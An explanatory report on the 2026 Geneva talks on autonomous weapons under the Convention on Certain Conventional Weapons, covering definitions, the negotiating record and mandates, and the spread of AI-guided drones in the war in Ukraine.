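# Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva and the Spread of AI-Guided Weapons in Ukraine and Gaza

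## What autonomous weapons are and how Geneva makes weapons law

On 21 November 2026, a week-long United Nations conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to keep discussing autonomous weapons until 2028. Governments had taken up the subject there in 2013. By the time of the conference, soldiers in Ukraine were using AI-guided drones every day.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most of the drones in Ukraine are not autonomous in this sense, because a person usually picks the target and software helps with the flying. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists cite only select instances of armed drones striking independently, and do not describe a widespread rollout. The weapons under discussion in Geneva therefore differ from those in daily use, though a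 change of software or orders is sometimes enough to turn one into the other.

### Two definitions

The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The 2023 version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this definition dropped the word "human", which came before "operator" in the 2012 version. Since the department also defines an operator as a person, the change makes no obvious difference. The directive may yet change more substantially. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon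 to rewrite it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, starts from nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also describes how the weapons work. After activation, sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. If the measurements match a stored description, which the ICRC calls a generalised target profile, the weapon fires. The person who switched it on has chosen a kind of target, a place and a period, but has not chosen, and will probably not know, which object the weapon hits or when.

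Autonomous weapons raise a legal worry because the laws of war require people to judge whether an attack is lawful in its circumstances. The ICRC argues that a commander using one has to make that judgement before launch, for every strike the weapon might carry out across its whole area and period of operation. It thinks this is feasible only under tight limits, and it wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

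An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. A landmine qualifies because it has a sensor, the pressure plate, and a target profile, which is anything heavy enough to set it off. The ICRC also counts the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, the systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area before they dive on a target. Most autonomous weapons now in use attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, usually with an operator who can stop them. The dispute in Geneva is about weapons that move around and pick out vehicles or people, and few people there worry about the guns that defend ships.

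The two definitions share a core but cover different weapons. Directive 3000.09, for example, does not apply to mines. Negotiators who disagree about whether autonomous weapons are decades old or only now arriving may therefore both be right, because they are using different definitions.

### The steps of an attack

An attack on a moving target has six steps. A person or a machine searches an area, detects an object, identifies it, decides to attack it, steers a weapon towards it and strikes. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain and divide it in various ways, but these six steps are enough to tell the systems apart.

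Suppose a crew has orders to stop enemy supply trucks on a road ten kilometres behind the front. The crew has a small drone with a camera and an explosive charge, and can carry out the attack in four ways.

In the simplest version, the pilot flies the drone over a video link, finds a truck, judges that it belongs to the enemy and marks it on the screen. Software then keeps the truck in the middle of the picture and flies the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. This is mainly used against jamming, because the drone no longer needs the radio link, which often fails close to the target. A person has made every judgement about the truck, but once the link has gone, nobody can call the drone back if a bus full of civilians pulls up alongside.

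The crew could instead use target recognition, which is software that detects and classifies objects in the camera's picture. It draws a box around anything that looks like a truck, including one that a tired pilot would miss under a camouflage net. The label "truck" doesn't show whether the driver is a soldier or a farmer, so the pilot judges that, decides whether to attack, and flies the drone in by hand.

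Targeting decision support software can run at headquarters instead of on the drone. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and records of earlier flights to list vehicles that probably carry ammunition. An officer approves one of them, and the crew attacks it with an ordinary drone.

Finally, the crew can load a target profile for military trucks, launch the drone towards the road and go back under cover. The drone flies up and down the road until something matches the profile, then dives on it. Nobody approves the particular truck, so the drone is an autonomous weapon when used this way.

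| Step | Terminal guidance | Target recognition | Targeting decision support | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | person | person | software | software |
| Detect | person | software | software | software |
| Identify | person | software proposes, person judges | software proposes, person judges | software |
| Decide | person | person | person | software |
| Steer | software | person | person | software |
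| Strike | software | person | person | software |

Both definitions depend on the fourth row. The ICRC excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already defined, and its paper does not cover decision support tools. The Department of Defense puts terminal guidance and target recognition in a separate class of semi-autonomous weapons. Their software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which target is chosen.

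Armies can automate nearly everything in a weapon and still keep it in the semi-autonomous class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. The drones carried software that could identify and prioritise targets and keep the drones flying after the signal was lost. They were not autonomous weapons because operators still selected the final targets on their screens.

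### Human in the loop

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon counts this second kind as autonomous and calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

A drone's hardware does not determine which arrangement applies. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can find and track targets by itself, and has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. This restraint comes from the design of the controls and from standing procedure, so an army could presumably relax it without building a new drone, and an inspector would see no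 difference from the outside.

The same difficulty affects evidence from battlefields. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had worked as an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer disputes this and intends the drone for missions that a human operator carries out in full.

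Some cases fall between choosing one target and choosing a kind of target. The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and still counts the weapon as semi-autonomous. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad to count as a group. By this rule, a drone sent against the convoy that a scout saw at noon is semi-autonomous even if software picks which truck to hit, while a drone sent against any military truck on the road is autonomous. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a tank formation scatters during the twenty minutes that drones take to reach it. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets.

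US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than a human in the loop and one with no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. They have a point, since nobody wants a sailor to have to approve each shot at an incoming missile, but such a vague standard is of little help in drafting a treaty.

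### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to limit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. According to ABC News, 128 countries have ratified it. The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text contains general provisions, on matters such as membership and amendment, and whose five protocols limit particular weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and explosives left behind after a war. To join, a state must accept at least two protocols. Supporters of a CCW treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be a sixth protocol.

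The member states make the decisions. They meet once a year and hold a larger review conference about every five years; the seventh was in November 2026. Between these meetings they can hand a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is open to every member state, and most of the people who speak in it are diplomats. One such group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. It writes reports but cannot adopt a treaty, and the annual meeting or the review conference decides what to do with the reports.

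At every level the states work by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no member state objects. Delegates do not vote. The chair puts forward a text and asks for objections, and a single one is enough to stop it. The rule applies to procedure as well as substance. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia held up the agenda on the first day of the November conference and, on the last night, got "negotiate" replaced by "elaborate" in the final decision. (Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the outcome, but the Associated Press also reported the word "elaborate".)

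No state has to join a new protocol, but the consensus rule lets a state that dislikes one block it for everyone instead of simply staying out. Supporters of the rule argue that it keeps the large military powers in the negotiations. A ban signed only by unarmed states removes few weapons from the battlefield, and governments are more likely to keep rules that they have accepted themselves.

### From a mandate to a law in force

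A treaty under the CCW begins with a mandate, a formal decision about what a group may work on. Much of the quarrelling in Geneva is about mandates, over smaller differences in wording than an outsider would expect. In 2023, states asked the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This allowed the group to write down what a treaty might contain without any government conceding that there would be one.

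A negotiating mandate goes further, because it is a formal decision by states to begin negotiating a legal text. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the mandate that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in October 2026. An expert group would have negotiated for twenty-five days over three sessions in 2027 and sent a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The proposal fixed the kind of document and the date but listed no specific prohibitions, leaving the contents to the negotiators.

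If negotiators finish a text, the member states have to adopt it, again by consensus. Each government then decides whether to join. With most treaties, a government first signs to express an intention to join, and is bound only when it later ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. Later CCW protocols require no signature. A state that already belongs to the convention notifies the United Nations that it consents to be bound. The protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth such notice, and only for the states that have given one.

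One government can therefore block a protocol when states set the mandate, during drafting, or at adoption. After that, it can only refuse to join. Even if the seven countries' proposal had passed unchanged and twenty states had consented within days of adoption in late 2027, the protocol would not have come into force until around the middle of 2028. It would probably have taken longer, because parliaments rarely act within days.

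### The pacing problem and lead time

Writers on law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to change faster than the law meant to govern it. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, made the same point about the November conference when he told reporters, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The term does not cover a government that has had enough time to agree to a law but does not want one.

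Governments' lead time is the number of years between their recognising a danger and the wide fielding of the technology. Fielding means routine use by combat units, so a test or a single reported strike does not count. The start is fairly easy to date, because CCW states put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013, a year after the first Pentagon directive. The end depends on which weapons count as autonomous. Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s and, according to Just Security, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If it counts, armies had autonomous weapons some twenty years before the talks began, and governments had no lead time. But if only drones that choose among vehicles or people count, and the activists are right that these have not spread widely, the lead time had still not run out in November 2026.

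## The negotiating record: what thirteen years of talks produced

In November 2013, CCW member states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Every mandate they have adopted since has needed every member's consent, so each went only as far as the least willing government would accept. The mandates have moved slowly from discussing the subject to drafting a document about it, but none commits any state to a treaty.

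### From informal meetings to a draft

The talks began with three informal meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Diplomats listened to invited experts and negotiated nothing. In December 2016 a review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts, through a decision in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), and the group first met in November 2017. In 2019 the states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

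Supporters of a treaty sought a negotiating mandate at the next review conference, in December 2021, but failed. Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed it. According to the United Nations (2022), the conference instead told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which could mean anything from a treaty to guidance on good practice.

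In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, called on governments to start negotiating a binding treaty and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. (ABC News later described 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, but the original appeal was for finishing them.) A month later the CCW states gave the expert group its mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and report to the 2026 review conference. The group was therefore due to deliver a list of things a treaty might contain in the same year that Guterres wanted the treaty finished.

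### Ninety-seven days

The expert group has held 97 days of formal meetings. This figure counts every weekday between the opening and closing dates of each session.

| Year | Sessions | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13–17 November | 5 |
| 2018 | 9–13 April, 27–31 August | 10 |
| 2019 | 25–29 March, 20–21 August | 7 |
| 2020 | 21–25 September | 5 |
| 2021 | 3–13 August, 24 September–1 October, 2–8 December | 20 |
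| 2022 | 7–11 March, 25–29 July | 10 |
| 2023 | 6–10 March, 15–19 May | 10 |
| 2024 | 4–8 March, 26–30 August | 10 |
| 2025 | 3–7 March, 1–5 September | 10 |
| 2026 | 2–6 March, 31 August–4 September | 10 |

The meetings took up 97 days over ten years (5 + 10 + 7 + 5 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10), or about four and a half months of working days.

The count leaves out much of the work. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes his September 2026 report to a preparatory meeting for the conference. He said the group had met for 30 formal days in his three years and that he had also convened numerous informal consultations. Governments also wrote papers between sessions. But the group could adopt a text only in a formal session, and the body above it met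 even less. Its annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

The states have scheduled two five-day sessions for 2027, the same ten-day total as in every year since 2022. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027, which would run into 2029 at the current rate.

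### What the group agreed in September 2026

In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a draft he first presented to the group in 2024 and revised as governments commented. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". By then, several governments had told the United Nations (2025) in a joint paper that the draft was already "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate". Others wanted changes, and the group used all the time it had.

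The last session officially ended on Friday 4 September 2026. That evening, In den Bosch proposed stopping the clock, a custom that formally keeps a meeting on its last day however late it runs. The states adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday.

Its most useful part is probably its definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript of the final evening, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording about what it was designed for. A drone like the Kargu-2, for example, counts if it can identify, select and attack targets without intervention, even if its manufacturer declares that it is meant for missions with a human operator.

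The group also had to decide how the definition applies to a weapon sent against several targets at once. The definition excludes the weapon if the people planning the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, but includes it if they have named only a class of targets and the system chooses among them. This nearly matches the Pentagon's rule for distinguishing semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, so on this point at least, the states seem to have agreed on a distinction that the American armed forces can already accept.

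The rules that follow the definition are weaker than the drafts were. They affirm that the laws of war apply and that complying with them requires control and human judgment. They restrict systems that cannot comply, and they include measures on reducing risk and on accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what went missing because Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes:

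- references to the design and development of the weapons
- the wider body of international law, which left only the laws of war
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Without the wider body of international law, the text has little to offer on police or border guards who use such weapons in peacetime, where human rights law is the main constraint. The loss of predictability and reliability is more serious, because engineers can test both before a weapon reaches the front. The remaining requirement, that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, is vaguer. But In den Bosch said that the measures on risk cover various stages of a weapon's life, so the removal of "design and development" may not confine the text to the battlefield.

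Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the report a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria, which has led the diplomatic campaign for a treaty, told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to negotiate on the basis of the report.

Other governments accepted the text on the understanding that it would change nothing. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the word "must" in the report only restates obligations that each state already has. This reading matters in practice because the report calls for legal reviews of new weapons, which many states are obliged to conduct under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but Turkey has never joined that protocol. Turkey also denied that "control and human judgment"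 requires constant direct control over a weapon, and said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. The September consensus was therefore on the wording, and Austria and Turkey drew opposite conclusions about where it led.

The report left that disagreement to the review conference. It recommended that the conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

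### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC favours a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Many of the states that want a treaty support the same structure.

The prohibitions would cover autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes unpredictable weapons as those whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, because of their design or how they are used. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) reviewed the draft report and recommended adding a ban on systems "designed or used to target humans directly" and limiting all other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature".

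Under the laws of war, a tank is a military objective by nature because it has no civilian purpose. A farmhouse becomes a lawful target only if soldiers are using it, and a bridge may become one because of its location. A sensor can recognise a tank by its shape, but the shape of a farmhouse does not show who is inside.

Under the ICRC's proposal, a crew could send a drone to hunt along a road for a model of armoured truck that only armies drive, provided that the crew could predict the drone's effects and kept to the other limits. The crew could not send it after pickup trucks, which both fighters and farmers use, even if every pickup on the road that day was carrying ammunition. The crew also could not load a target profile for infantry. Under the September report, all three missions might be lawful if the commander exercised enough control and judgment to comply with the existing laws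 of war, and each government would decide how much was enough.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that the big advantages of autonomous weapons can reduce the harm from their use. This argument about accuracy has some force against a ban on all autonomous weapons. It has less force against the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, because a very accurate drone can still hit a pickup that is not a military target. The ban on targeting people also rests on a moral objection that better sensors would not remove. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

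### Counting the supporters

Three figures for the support behind a treaty circulated in the autumn of 2026, and they measure different things.

The largest comes from the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. On 29 October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW states to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering autonomous weapons. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). An instrument can be a voluntary declaration, so a government could vote for the resolution without wanting a treaty. General Assembly resolutions also do not bind the CCW.

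The committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the result has changed little. The ICRC reports 164 votes in favour of the first resolution, which Austria tabled with 43 co-sponsors. There were 161 in 2024 and, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, 156 in 2025. The first resolution stressed the urgent need to address the problem, while the 2026 resolution asked for negotiations. Supporters have thus kept almost all their votes for a stronger request, but they have not won over the few states that can block it in Geneva.

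The second figure comes from the campaigners at Stop Killer Robots, who published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* halfway through the November conference. This figure is more relevant because it measures support for a binding treaty, but it depends on how the campaigners interpret each government's statements. The legal news service JURIST describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is a looser test than the title suggests.

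The smallest figure comes from Human Rights Watch, which said in September that 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, wanted to move to negotiations. Those 70 are 55 per cent of the CCW's 128 members, enough for an ordinary majority but short of the 86 needed for two thirds. Neither majority would be sufficient, because the CCW decides by consensus.

### The November 2026 conference

There were two proposals for a treaty before the conference opened. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted a draft protocol within a year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower plan, with fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of that period. Løvold reports that Schialer and Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, began closed consultations with governments five days later.

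Schialer's plan gave reluctant governments an extra year, but it still called for a protocol, which is a treaty, and that was what they disliked most. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat, a news outlet that covers the UN in Geneva. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions" and that states should decide for themselves how to control their weapons.

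The large European powers stood in between. In September Britain had asked for a new mandate that would build on the group's report and "command broad support", without calling for negotiations on a treaty. France and Germany jointly proposed a political declaration in 2017, and in 2022 they joined other European states in proposing to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. But none of the three signed the seven countries' proposal. China also avoided a clear commitment. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and expected a mandate that everyone could accept.

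Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November, in an argument over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The observer was the European Union, which takes part in the CCW without being a member. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and that delegates worked informally all week. Rauf was giving his personal views and is also critical of the EU, which he thinks many delegations regard as disruptive.

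Guterres, in a video message, urged the delegates to "seize this moment" and negotiate a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By Rauf's account, Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate. During the last night, "negotiate" was also changed to "elaborate". In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the states agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that they put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, and that the group is to recommend one or the other.

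| | Formal meeting days | Intended result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | 25 in 2027 | draft protocol | one year |
| Peru | 15 in 2027, 15 in 2028 | draft protocol | two years |
| United States | not specified | non-binding agreement | five years |
| Adopted mandate | 10 in 2027 | instrument of undecided legal force | two years |

The adopted mandate kept Peru's timetable but took much of its content from the opponents. It also gave the group a third fewer days in 2027 than Peru had proposed.

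### Progress or delay

The Swiss government, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed the result, calling the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told reporters that the result was a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

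The International Committee of the Red Cross said it "regrets" that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to JURIST. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, the campaign had told states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". The mandate they adopted leaves the most important part of the outcome open.

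The optimists' best evidence is the wording of successive mandates, which has become more definite each time. The group was to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021, formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and elaborate "an instrument" in 2026. It also has an agreed definition to start from, which it lacked in 2021, and the new mandate does not prevent it from drafting a complete treaty.

But in 2026, after five years and 50 meeting days, the states again told the group to elaborate something "by consensus," as they had in 2021. A government that opposes a treaty gave up very little by agreeing. It can take part in the drafting for two years, weaken the text, and then insist in 2028 that the result be voluntary. The Swiss description seems fair for the definition and the draft rules. But the conference postponed the decision on whether there will be a treaty, and the same states will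 be able to block it when it comes back.

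## Evidence from Ukraine: how AI-guided drones reached the front

Ukraine and Russia put AI into their attack drones mainly because of radio jamming. Between 2024 and 2026, while the expert group in Geneva worked on its rolling text, terminal guidance went from a small Ukrainian order to daily use at the front. Drones that choose their own targets have spread more slowly, and their numbers are much harder to establish.

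### Jamming and the last stretch

The usual attack drone in Ukraine is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. A radio link carries the video to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone. A jammer breaks the link by broadcasting stronger noise on the same frequencies. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025. He joined excited about "a cutting-edge tool" and left "a bit disillusioned". Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, quotes his complaint that standard FPV drones are "highly susceptible" to jamming.

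The most detailed account of the problem is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

The interviews show that the link tends to fail during the drone's final approach, when the pilot needs it most, because Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even when the link works, it can lag by two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers at the truck on the screen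 is likely to miss it.

Terminal guidance avoids most of these difficulties, because the pilot only has to keep the link long enough to mark a target. It works better the farther away the software can recognise the target. CSIS reports that recognition range grew from 300 metres to an average of a kilometre in combat. The longer range lets the pilot mark the target while the picture is still clear, whereas at 300 metres the drone has already reached the edge of the jammed zone.

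Some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable instead, which no jammer can affect. But the drone has to carry the cable and can't fly further than the cable reaches.

### Manpower and cost

Both armies wanted software for the last stretch in particular because of jamming. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers gave it a reason to automate everything else. Officials and manufacturers repeatedly told Bondar that the army's central aim was to replace soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems, although nobody had written this down as a strategy.

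Drone pilots are especially scarce because flying an FPV drone takes long practice and the enemy targets skilled pilots. According to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews from early 2026, Russia's Rubicon drone centre has made killing Ukrainian operators a priority. Software reduces the need for skill. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day.

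Operators at the front told Bondar that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 per cent. Bondar estimates that, overall, automating the last stretch of the flight raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

If each flight has the same chance of success, the average number of drones a crew needs per hit is one divided by that chance. That is about seven drones at 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7) and between one and two at 75 per cent (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.3). The interviewees gave similar figures from experience, saying they needed eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it.

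| | Pilot only | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Drones per hit, full range | 5–10 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Drones per hit, middle of range | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Cost per hit, assumed prices | about $3,300 | $800 |

The last row assumes, for illustration, that a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, put the price of its guidance at $50 to $100. On these assumptions, guidance would save money if it added less than $2,000 to the price of each drone, so cost was unlikely to delay adoption for long.

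The percentages are estimates from interviews with people in the trade, some of whom sell the software, and not results from published tests. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times, which fits the cautious ends of the two ranges (70 ÷ 20 = 3.5), while the middle of each range gives five. A success does not necessarily mean a destroyed tank, because the software brings the drone to within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the weak spot. The best pilots gain least, since going from 40 to 75 per cent doesn't quite double their hits. The main effect is that a newly trained soldier can do better than an expert could before, which is useful to an army short of people.

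Few units had the software at the time. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones its industry built that year. Bondar also concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Sensors failed in harsh weather, and software had trouble following fast-moving or camouflaged targets.

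### From short range to medium range

According to Axe, short-range FPV drones were the first to get AI guidance on a large scale, starting in 2025. Medium-range drones followed in 2026. These fixed-wing aircraft can attack up to about 240 kilometres behind the front, and that spring they began persistently hitting Russian supply convoys. Keeping a radio link is harder at such distances, so these drones presumably depend more on software.

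A defence source told Janes, a publisher of military intelligence, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in the three months to early September 2026, and that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet is a medium-range drone with a range of over 200 kilometres. Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes it.

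Ten thousand drones in three months is about 109 a day (10,000 ÷ 92). In one quarter, Ukraine used as many drones of this one model as there were AI-enhanced drones in its whole 2024 order. The 10,000 figure comes from one unnamed source, but it fits Axe's estimate that Ukrainian industry builds tens of thousands of medium-range drones a year.

AI-guided drones are still a small part of the war. In June, Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* that the two armies launch thousands of drones at each other every day and that pilots still fly most of them. About a hundred Hornets would be a few per cent of that total. Nobody has published a comparable count of short-range drones with AI guidance, which are probably far more numerous.

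The Red Cross's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature could affect the medium-range strikes. Axe's article shows a Hornet about to hit a Russian van, which is not military by nature. The proposed rule would forbid the strike if software chose the van, but would not apply if a person did.

### The Russian side

Russia has said less and less about its military AI since 2022, so most of what outsiders know comes from Ukrainians who examine crashed Russian drones. Ukraine began with better software and better-organised data, while Russia has more resources and centralised factories that can copy a successful design in large numbers. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, told Euromaidan Press in early 2026 that Russian operators still had to choose the target, but their drones could increasingly pursue it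 without help.

OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the Russian V2U drone as able to search for, recognise and attack targets without any link to an operator. It also reports that the V2U has attacked groups of people, including at markets. An AI system wrote this summary, and it is weak evidence of what the V2U does in practice. A drone that explodes in a market without a link to an operator may have recognised people there, or it may have flown to preset coordinates.

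The same ambiguity affects the long-range Geran drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, which are based on an Iranian design. The newer types have jet engines and are harder to shoot down. The Ukrainian air force counted 77 drones launched on the night before 2 December 2026, 52 of them jet-powered (Rannou, 2026, *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*). Russia attacked Kyiv with 35 more during the day. TSN's *Russia attacked Kyiv with dozens of jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026) compares the jet-powered drones to cruise missiles. Shandra (2026), in *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine*, describes the wider campaign that winter against power, water and bridges.

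The drones that struck Kyiv that day used an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia began developing such systems in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites. Some of its designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, though Kryzhanivska does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. Geran drones work better at night, and analysts suspect that Russia flew them by day to train and calibrate its autonomous systems for later attacks. This is plausible because cameras capture more detail in daylight, but the analysts are guessing at Russia's motives.

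Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, told Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, that jamming could neither bring down nor redirect the drones, and that all the missiles that work against them are imported. Drones that lose their course hit whatever they have reached. If he is right, the 2 December attack is clearer evidence that the drones navigate autonomously than that they choose targets autonomously. This may be worse for people in Kyiv, because a drone that has lost its course is not aimed at any particular target.

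### How quickly designs change

In the first nine months of 2024, Ukraine approved 140 unmanned aircraft designs and configurations for use, according to CSIS. That is about one every two days. Many presumably differ only in size or payload, but the count leaves out changes to software, which are more frequent.

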